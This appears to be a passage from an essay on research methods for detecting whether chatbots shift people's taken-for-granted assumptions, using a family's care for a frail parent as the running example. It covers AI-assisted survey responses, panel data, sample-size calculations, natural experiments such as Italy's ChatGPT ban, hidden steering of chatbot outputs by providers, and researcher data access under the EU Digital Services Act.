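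Survey respondents can use chatbots to answer questions too. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct estimate of how often they do. The researchers studied 408 workers on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. With permission, they compared the workers' ChatGPT histories with their records of 712,930 completed studies, and found that ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of the studies. The share did not rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Most of the workers (68%) had used ChatGPT this way at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

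The researchers also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and asked some directly whether they had ever used AI to help with a study. About 11% said yes. The others took part in a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without revealing who did it. Each person reports how many statements on a list are true, and only some people's lists include the sensitive statement. If the average is 1.50 without it and 1.64 with it, about 14% of people must have counted it. The list experiment's estimate was also 14%, too close to the 11% from the direct question to show that people had been hiding their AI use.

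Other estimates are much higher, partly because researchers count different things:

| What researchers counted | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Prolific studies in which ChatGPT contributed to an answer | 1% |
| Prolific workers who said in June 2026 that they use AI to produce or choose answers | 6% |
| Participants from one online platform who said they use AI for open-ended questions | 34% |
| Participants whose written answers suggested AI use, Prolific, 2025 | Under 10% |
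| The same on Amazon's Mechanical Turk | Over 80% |
| Participants who failed tests for AI agents, seven platforms | 6% to 41% |

The second figure comes from *Hybrid Panels* (2026) and the third from *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025). *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) compared Prolific with Mechanical Turk, using only 250 people. The last row, from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, covers programs that complete a survey by themselves. Of the people who took the tests in person, 2.4% also failed them. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, cites his company's own comparison of ten platforms, which found such agents in at most 1% of responses outside Mechanical Turk, but Prolific has an interest in a low figure.

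The 1% is probably the best guide to ordinary studies on Prolific, but it could be too low, since three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services that the researchers could not see. Open-ended questions are among the best ways to measure a default, but the 1% is no guide to those questions on other platforms. Suppose 30% of people name a care home first, and chatbots always do. If chatbots answer for 10% of respondents, the figure rises to 37% even though nobody's default has changed. If they answer for 1%, it rises to only 30.7%. Multiple-choice questions are not a safe alternative, because about half of the assisted submissions in the study by Sehgal and colleagues involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers.

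Removing answers that look AI-written could also remove the change researchers are looking for. Rilla and colleagues ran nine AI agents through their survey and found that open text distinguished them from people better than ratings or timing did. Pew's coders likewise identified probable AI answers partly by their overly formal style. But if people had come to think and write more like chatbots, their own answers would look suspicious too. Records of pasting and typing are a better basis for exclusion because they don't depend on what the answer says. Spoken interviews avoid most of the problem.

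### Why the young may change first

Even good measures could miss a drift if researchers looked for it in the wrong people. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two accounts of how adults' views develop. In one, people update, so that

this year's answer = last answer + whatever has changed since.

In the other, people settle early in life, so that

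this year's answer = a fixed personal baseline + a passing deviation.

To test whether people update their opinions or hold settled ones, Kiley and Vaisey used the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014. If people update, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If their opinions are settled, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well.

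One question was whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third interview. The actual number was 147, about 18 more, which suggests a lasting change in fewer than 1% of the sample.

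Of 183 questions, about 40% showed no evidence of lasting change, and most of the rest showed it in very few people. Some of the evidence for lasting change came from younger adults. For example, on the question of whether most people can be trusted, there was no such evidence among people over 30. Gay rights were an exception, with lasting change on all six questions during years when the subject was constantly in the news. Changes in public behaviour, such as joining a party or attending church, lasted better than changes in private attitudes.

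If most adults' assumptions are already settled, a society's assumptions change mainly as younger people replace older ones. Suppose that, ten years from now, people who grew up with chatbots make up 15% of adults, and 60% of them think of paid care first, compared with 40% of everyone older. The national figure would be 43%, only 3 points higher than if the younger group had matched the older one. An ordinary poll could miss that difference, but a comparison of age groups would show a 20-point gap. Researchers would still have to compare people who were 20 in different years, because 20-year-olds have always differed from 60-year-olds in some ways.

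Paid care may not follow this pattern, however. When the survey asked whether ageing parents should live with their children, older respondents showed more lasting change than younger ones. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not have to think about such questions until later in life. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six longer-running panels, also points to evidence that people's attitudes and values change after major life events. The daughter is 52 and is asking about her father for the first time, so she may be more open to a new assumption than a student who often asks a chatbot about essays. Researchers should therefore look for drift among both young adults and people facing a new problem.

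### A set of questions about one assumption

The assumption in the daughter's case is that a family arranges and pays for a frail parent's care. The questions below start with those that reveal least about the subject, so that earlier questions influence later answers as little as possible.

| Order | Question | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A man of 81 lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. What will his family probably do? | The first arrangement mentioned, and the words for it |
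| 2 | What else could they do? Name everything you can think of. | Whether anyone mentions living together or caring for him themselves |
| 3 | His daughter spends 5 (or 10, 15 or 20) hours a week looking after him. Is that a little or a lot? | The number at which "a little" becomes "a lot" |
| 4 | How many families out of 100 would pay for help? What would your neighbours think of a family that did not? | Prevalence estimates and perceived norms |
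| 5 | Is it better for families to care for a frail parent themselves or to pay someone? Should the state pay for more care at home? | Stated opinions |

The second question matters most for doxa because it tests whether people can think of an alternative. The first part of the fifth question deliberately covers the same subject as the other questions. In the Rwandan study, the questions about norms covered different subjects from the questions about beliefs, which made the results hard to compare.

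A random part of the sample would answer only the fifth question, to check that the earlier ones had not influenced people's opinions. Some interviews would be in person. Researchers would repeat the survey every two years with new samples and also re-interview some of the same people, as the General Social Survey did. They would need roughly 4,800 people to answer the opinion questions each time to estimate a change in opinion to within about 2 percentage points.

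In a hypothetical case of drift without opinion change, the share of people who mention paid care first rises from 40% to 55% over six years. The share who think of living together at all falls from 70% to 50%, and people come to see 10 hours of a daughter's time as a lot, when the figure used to be 15. Yet 60% still say that families should do the caring themselves, with a margin of error that rules out a change of more than 3 points. The shifts also appear in spoken interviews and are still present two years later.

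Other results would count against it:

| Result | More likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Opinions move about as much as the other answers | People changed their minds, and a poll would have detected it |
| People say "respite care" more often but name the same arrangements | A new term for an old assumption |
| The first answer changes, but people list as many alternatives as before | A new default that people do not take for granted |
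| People list more alternatives, and opinions divide | The assumption has become a matter of dispute |
| Only online answers change | Chatbots are answering for some respondents |
| The change has gone two years later | A passing reaction, perhaps to the news |
| Nothing changes, and the margins of error are small | No drift in this assumption |

Researchers should commit to these interpretations before they see any results. If they test six independent measures at the usual 5% significance level, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one will appear to change even if nothing has happened.

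Researchers should also record what share of families pay for care. If it rises from 30% to 45%, people who think of paid care first may simply have noticed what their neighbours are doing. Their assumptions would still have drifted, but their neighbours' behaviour could explain the change without any influence from chatbots.

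## How could a change be attributed to AI?

Suppose real surveys matched the hypothetical results on elderly care, and the share of people whose first thought is paid care rose over six years while opinions stayed flat. Chatbots spread during those years, but so did many other things.

To attribute the rise to chatbots, researchers would have to show that it was larger than it would have been without them. They would also need to know what chatbots had been telling people, since replies that mostly suggested the spare room are unlikely to have made paid care the default. The rise would have to come after people began asking chatbots for this kind of advice, and be larger where they asked more often. The last two conditions could easily be met by coincidence. Any product that busy city-dwellers took up after 2022 would meet them if the same people were also the first to pay for care.

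### Rival explanations

| Rival | How it could produce the same rise | A sign that it did |
|---|---|---|
| News events | A man dies after a fall while living with relatives, and paid care starts to look safer | The rise starts within weeks of the event, among users and non-users alike |
| Social media | Professional carers become popular on video sites | The rise follows video watching among people who never use chatbots |
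| Changes in families | People have fewer siblings and longer working hours, so more of them pay for care | The rise matches the real share of families who pay |
| Generational change | People who never lived with a grandparent replace people who did | Each generation's answers stay the same while the national figure moves |
| Differences between users and non-users | People with well-paid office jobs use chatbots more and can afford carers | Users already gave different answers before they started |

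Generational change is the hardest of these to separate from AI, because chatbots may contribute to it. Young adults may pick up an assumption from a chatbot and keep it as they age, but the national figure would change in the same way if they had picked it up from television. Comparing 20-year-olds in different years removes the effect of age, but not the effects of everything else that changed between those years.

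### Withholding a chatbot or altering it

Random assignment addresses all these rival explanations at once, because news, family size and other factors should be similar on average in both groups. Researchers can randomize either who gets a chatbot or what the chatbot does.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is an example of the first kind. For 21 days, participants either chatted with Replika, a companion chatbot, or played word games. The researchers invited them to another survey four weeks after the final interview. Both groups had a new daily task, so having one can't explain a difference between them. But a trial like this measures the combined effect of everything about the chatbot, including its company and its advice. If the Replika users had come to think differently about old age, the researchers could not have said which part was responsible.

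Trials that compare people with and without access to AI are also becoming harder to run, because more than a billion people use it and those who still don't are unusual. Researchers could pay users to stop for six months, but those users would keep whatever they had already absorbed and would still read their colleagues' AI-written emails.

The eight-week trial by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla is of the second kind. It isolated the effect of an added slant, but not the effect of any assumptions that the slanted and ordinary chatbots shared.

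Researchers could avoid this problem by removing a suspected tilt instead of adding one, for example by using a version that also mentions the spare room. Such a trial tests one tilt at a time, and only tilts somebody has noticed.

### How many people would a trial need?

Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. With two groups of equal size, each group then needs about

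2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

people, where *d* is the effect in SD. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 2 is there because chance affects the averages of both groups. Since *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

The table applies this to the 0.14 SD effect of GPT-4o's historical summaries and the 0.034 SD effect of eight weeks of covert argument, both from earlier experiments.

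| People needed in each group | Effect of 0.14 SD | Effect of 0.034 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect measure, no spillover | 800 | 13,600 |
| Measure with a reliability of 0.5 | 1,600 | 27,200 |
| Spillover that halves the difference | 3,200 | 54,400 |
| Both | 6,400 | 108,800 |

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people rather than noise, such as a careless click or a passing mood. At a reliability of 0.5, half of the variation is noise. This makes the SD of the answers about 1.4 times what it would be without noise, so the same shift is only 0.71 times as large when measured in SDs, and the required sample size doubles. A reliability of 0.5 is not especially pessimistic for a single question about a default, because the first arrangement that comes to someone's mind may well differ from one day to the next. Asking about several families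 instead of one would raise reliability. The table's larger figures are somewhat too high because they ignore the noise in the original experiments' own questions.

By the same formula, a group of about 1,050, roughly a third of the participants in the eight-week trial, gives 80% power only for effects of 0.12 SD or more. Adjusting for people's views measured beforehand reduces the number of participants needed. If answers before and after correlate at 0.7, that number falls by about half, because it is multiplied by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. But asking people beforehand who will look after a frail parent may alert them to the assumption under study. Researchers could ask the question months earlier, among many unrelated ones, or ask only a random half of the participants.

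The timing of the final survey matters even more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the effect of a persuasive AI conversation fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points when researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Detecting the smaller effect takes about 46 times as many people. A study of what people take for granted has to measure the effect that lasts, so it needs the larger sample.

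### How spillover hides an effect

Suppose chatbots shift their users' idea of normal care by 0.2 SD. Non-users shift by 0.1 SD, because they talk to relatives who use chatbots, receive AI-written messages and fill in forms that a council drafted with a chatbot. Comparing the two groups would show a difference of 0.1 SD, half the real effect on users. If non-users eventually shifted by 0.2 SD too, the difference would be zero, even though the whole society had changed. This is the saturation problem from television research, and it gets worse the more widely an assumption spreads.

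Comparing words instead of people still requires a comparison group that AI has not affected. In their podcast study, Yakura and colleagues used a synthetic control that assumed ChatGPT had not affected the comparison words. They call this the "binding assumption" of their method, since ChatGPT could in principle shift all language. Liapis and Panagopoulos add that AI-written phrases can circulate among people and institutions even if no company retrains a model on them. Studies that treat model updates as natural experiments would miss that circulation.

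One remedy is to randomize whole towns. Researchers could offer the altered chatbot to nobody in some towns, to 30% of adults in others and to 60% in the rest. They would compare people who had not received it across the three kinds of town. If those people's assumptions shifted more where more of their neighbours had the chatbot, the difference would directly measure spillover.

Neighbours resemble each other, so each extra interview in the same town adds less information than one elsewhere. The required number grows by a factor of

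1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of people interviewed in each town and ρ is the correlation between neighbours' answers. With 50 interviews per town and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the study needs about twice as many people. Even this design works only for influence that stays within a town. It would miss articles and posts that the whole country reads.

### When a country loses access

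On 31 March 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and OpenAI blocked users there for about four weeks. Economists treated the ban as a natural experiment. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared the weekly activity of Italian software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with that of developers in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. This difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one. A temporary ban can give stronger evidence than a permanent one, because an outcome that moves when access stops and moves back when it returns is less likely to be a coincidence. However, *Beyond Code* notes that developers in the three countries may differ in ways that bias the comparison.

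The ban was also easy to evade. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian output fell sizeably but soon recovered, and attributes the recovery to users who got around the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports that Italian searches for VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, jumped on the first working day after the ban and returned to normal over the next three days.

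These studies measured work, which can suffer on the day a tool disappears. An assumption should fade much more slowly. Suppose years of chatbot use had shifted one by 0.2 SD, and people without a chatbot lost 10% of the remaining shift each week. After four weeks, the shift would have fallen by 0.07 SD, to 0.13 SD. A simple comparison would need about 3,300 people per group to detect that fall, or 13,300 if half of the users evaded the ban. If the assumption did not depend on repetition, it wouldn't fade at all. Finding no change during a ban could therefore mean that chatbots had never shifted the assumption or that they had shifted it permanently.

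Researchers would also need answers from before the suspension, so they would have to be running a regular survey already. Outages are even less useful because they usually last only hours. That may be long enough to show what people struggle to do without a chatbot, but not what they take for granted.

### When some places get it first

Companies often release a product in one country before another. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The United States, Britain and Canada had full access from 2 October, and Australia got it eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used this delay to estimate the tool's effect.

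Suppose the median petition had grown by 58 words in the three countries and by 4 words in Australia. The difference-in-differences estimate would be 54 words. The researchers did find an increase of 54 words, or about half. Petitions also became more alike, as their average similarity rose by 0.056 from 0.240 on a scale from −1 to 1. Before the tool was introduced, the most common verbs in titles were short ones such as "stop" and "let". Afterwards, "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. But petitions were no more likely to attract signatures or comments.

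The researchers assumed that, without the tool, petitions in all four countries would have followed parallel trends, and they checked that this had been true before the tool was introduced. Events during the eleven weeks could still have distorted the comparison. Australia, for example, held a national referendum in the second week. A wave of petitions about it would have made Australian petitions more alike, which would have hidden part of the tool's effect. To guard against such distortions, the researchers repeated the analysis with a synthetic control that also drew on New Zealand and India, and the results were similar.

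This is convincing evidence that the tool changed what people published, because the company, not the writers, chose the release dates. It is weak evidence that the writers themselves changed. The researchers estimate that AI generated more than half of the petitions written with access to the tool, so the tool may have produced all the new verbs. What people later write without the tool would be a better test, but the comparison ended after eleven weeks, when Australians got the tool too, and few companies will keep a successful product out of a country for years.

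The evidence is weaker when people choose for themselves when to start using an assistant. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied an American investment platform that added an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data link each investor's questions and the assistant's answers to later trades. After investors started using the assistant, their investment in index funds, which follow a whole market, rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual shares. The assistant may have caused this, but an investor might also have opened the assistant and bought an index fund because she had just decided to sort out her savings.

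Researchers who study care could combine such records with a start date that users do not choose. For example, if a government planned to give its social workers a chatbot one district at a time, it could randomize the order. Researchers could then survey families in districts with the chatbot and in districts still waiting for it.

### Outcomes that chatbots should not affect

Without randomization, negative controls can reveal some hidden differences. A negative control is an outcome that the suspected cause should not affect. If it changes anyway, something else is causing the change.

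Suppose heavy users of chatbots guess that 45 out of 100 families pay for a parent's care, and light users guess 38. The researchers also ask how many families own a dog, a subject on which an audit found no slant in chatbots' replies. Heavy users guess 40 and light users guess 35. Perhaps heavy users guess higher on everything. If that habit adds the same 5 points to both answers, only 2 of the 7 points on care could be due to chatbots.

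The donor words in the podcast study were close to negative controls, because ChatGPT had no tilt on them. Researchers would first need to check in a similar way whether chatbots show a tilt on questions about assumptions, and several controls would be better than one. A question about dog ownership can show whether heavy users tend to guess high in general, but not whether they live in cities where more families pay for care. A question about another service common in cities, such as paid dog-walking, would be a better control for that, provided that chatbots showed no tilt on it.

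### A chatbot that keeps things as they are

All these designs look for a change, but a chatbot could also prevent one. Suppose that without chatbots, the share of people who think of paid care first would have risen from 40% to 50% over ten years, because families are getting smaller. Chatbots keep describing a world in which relatives do the caring, and the share stays at 40%. The chatbots have had a 10-point effect, but the survey shows no change, so nobody investigates.

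If the share would have stayed at 40% without the chatbots, they have had no effect, however often they repeated the assumption. If it would have changed without them, they have had an effect by keeping it at 40%. The survey result is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires a good estimate of what would have happened without the chatbots, and such estimates are hardest to make for slow changes that never happened.

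An ordinary eight-week trial would not help either. If the share would have risen by one point a year without chatbots, it would have risen by only 0.15 points in that time, so both groups would finish almost where they started.

Researchers could get results sooner by giving people a reason to change their assumptions. They might show a documentary about families who hire carers to a random half of the participants, and independently give a random half of all participants a chatbot whose answers treat care by relatives as the default. Gorodnichenko and Heil crossed two treatments in this way in their inflation experiment. If the documentary changed people's defaults less when they also used the chatbot, the chatbot would be preserving the old assumption. The study would need to be large, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting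 one effect of the same size.

The possibility is worth testing because of the preference for existing policies that ScholarPeer described.

### Did the provider mean to do it?

Evidence that chatbots changed an assumption would not show that any company intended the change. A bias in a chatbot's replies might come from the text the model learned from, or from a company that quietly adjusts the replies. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the replies can't tell which.

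A language model gives every possible next word a probability. The company that runs the model can change these probabilities as it writes, without retraining it, by using

served probability ∝ model's probability × e^(λ*s*),

where *s* is a score for how much the company wants the word and λ is the strength of the adjustment. The symbol ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

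Suppose each option is a single word, and a model names paid care first in 60% of its replies and living together first in 40%. A company that wants 80% and 20% multiplies the first probability by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and the second by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Another company's model might have learned to answer 80% and 20% from its training text. The two products would give the same replies with the same frequency, so no number of test questions could distinguish them. Camargo proves that a company can imitate any pattern of replies in this way, as long as the original model gives some probability to every word the pattern requires.

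Hidden instructions and documents that a chatbot looks up can cause the same confusion. Auditors with a reference copy of the model could compare it with the public product, but a difference would show only that something had been altered. Camargo therefore proposes that secure hardware certify which model and settings are running, and that companies keep a signed log of every change. Neither measure would establish that the settings were fair. Camargo's paper is about what is technically possible and presents no evidence that any major provider secretly steers its chatbot's politics or recommendations.

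Even a complete log would not always show whether an effect was intended. A company worried about injuries and lawsuits might instruct its chatbot to suggest professional help whenever a user mentions a fall. It might not intend the resulting tilt towards paid care.

The daughter receives the same reply whatever caused its tilt, so a trial can measure the reply's effect without identifying the cause. The cause still matters for deciding who is responsible, what would fix the tilt, and where researchers should expect drift. A tilt from similar training data should appear in several companies' products, whereas secret steering would more likely appear in one, perhaps suddenly. A sudden change in one company's product would be only a clue to steering, since releasing a new version can also change a model's behaviour overnight.

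### What usage data can outsiders obtain?

Researchers also need to know what real users ask and what the AI tells them. Some get this from volunteers. The Replika trial collected conversations from participants who agreed to share them at the end, and a study of survey-takers described earlier examined ChatGPT histories with their owners' permission. Volunteers may differ from people who don't share their conversations, and they probably hold back the most private ones. Companies sometimes provide data too, as the investment platform did for Baldinger, but they can choose which researchers to help.

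European law is about to give researchers a stronger claim to data access. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* reports that ChatGPT was designated a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) notes that it is the first AI chatbot on the list. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so in early December 2026 researchers cannot yet insist on access.

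The law provides two kinds of access to data. Under one, researchers who meet certain conditions can ask a company directly for publicly accessible data, such as public posts, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that will handle requests about ChatGPT. This access is much less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network, because chatbot conversations are private.

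The second kind covers internal data and is open only to researchers whom a national regulator has vetted. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They have been able to apply online since 29 October 2025. The regulator has 80 working days, which it can extend, to send the company a formal request or explain why it won't. The company can then ask for changes to the request, for example because the data do not exist. Commercial secrecy is not an automatic reason to refuse, but it may require researchers to analyse the data inside a secure system without taking a copy.

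One limit on research into background assumptions is that researchers must be studying "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, civic discourse, public health and fundamental rights. A project on political assumptions could fit under civic discourse. It would be harder to fit a project on whether daughters think of the spare room, although the list includes respect for private and family life.

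The second limit is that the rules may not cover everything ChatGPT does. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it can converse with or without searching the web. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) relays a Politico report that ordinary conversations may remain largely outside the rules. A request for the names of local candidates would probably be covered, while a conversation about whom to vote for might not be. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) are more hopeful in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They note that the designation does not appear to separate search from chat, and argue that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

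Until someone settles this, researchers may be able to get data on the daughter's conversation only if ChatGPT searched the web before answering her. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page likewise reports monthly EU users only for ChatGPT's search features. Vermeulen and Lemoine put that number at 159.1 million and say it covers only some of ChatGPT's EU users.

The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether a similar product, the AI summaries in Google's search results, draws readers away from news sites. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says that companies should give vetted researchers documentation such as changelogs, which could help show when a chatbot's replies changed. But the right covers only data and does not oblige a company to run an experiment, so researchers who want random assignment still need a willing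 company or a chatbot of their own.

### A feasible study

A good study would combine a trial, which can establish a cause, with population surveys, which can show whether the same change is happening outside the trial. Researchers would first audit the main chatbots in several countries, using ordinary requests on about 30 practical subjects, such as care for frail parents, retirement and weddings. They would then pick ten subjects on which the replies clearly take one arrangement for granted and, as negative controls, ten on which they don't.

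In the trial, 8,000 adults would use the researchers' own chatbot for six months, knowing that the study varied some of its replies. When a participant first asked about one of the ten tilted subjects, the software would randomly assign them, with equal odds, to receive either ordinary replies on that subject, with the tilt left in place, or replies that added the options ordinary ones leave out. Because assignment would follow the question, both groups would include only people who had asked, so people who never raised the subject could not dilute the result.

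If participants raised two of the subjects on average, the trial would produce 16,000 first questions, 8,000 for each result of the coin flip. It could then detect an average effect of about 0.044 SD across the ten subjects, if one person's answers on different subjects were largely unrelated. Detecting an effect of 0.034 SD would take 13,600 participants. Even the smaller trial would be about two and a half times the size of the eight-week one, an ambitious but possible project for several universities working together.

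A month after the trial, participants would answer the questions described earlier, adapted to each subject. The margin of error for a difference in opinion would be about 1.5 points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, small enough that finding "no change" would be informative. Each participant would also name a relative or close friend, who would answer the same questions without having used the chatbot. If the friends and relatives of people who got heads differed from those of people who got tails, the tilt would have spread.

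Meanwhile, the researchers would put the same questions to new samples in each country every two years. Before each round, they would publish a prediction for every subject and country. For example, AI replies that assume paid care should shift people's defaults in a country where relatives usually provide care, but change little where most families already pay for it. A single other cause, such as longer working hours, would be unlikely to produce the predicted pattern across ten subjects and several countries without also affecting the negative controls. To measure exposure, the researchers would request monthly counts by region of conversations on each subject, under the Digital Services Act if it turns out to cover them, or estimate the counts from chat histories that volunteers share.

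If the trial found an effect and the surveys matched the predictions, it would be reasonable to attribute at least part of the change to chatbots. If survey answers changed but the trial found no effect, the rival explanations would become more likely, though six months may be too short for some assumptions to shift. If only the trial found an effect, perhaps too few people ask chatbots about such things, or what they see their neighbours do matters more.

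The audit is the weakest part of this plan, because auditors may share the assumptions they are looking for. The researchers should recruit auditors from countries where families arrange these things differently and ask them what the replies leave out.
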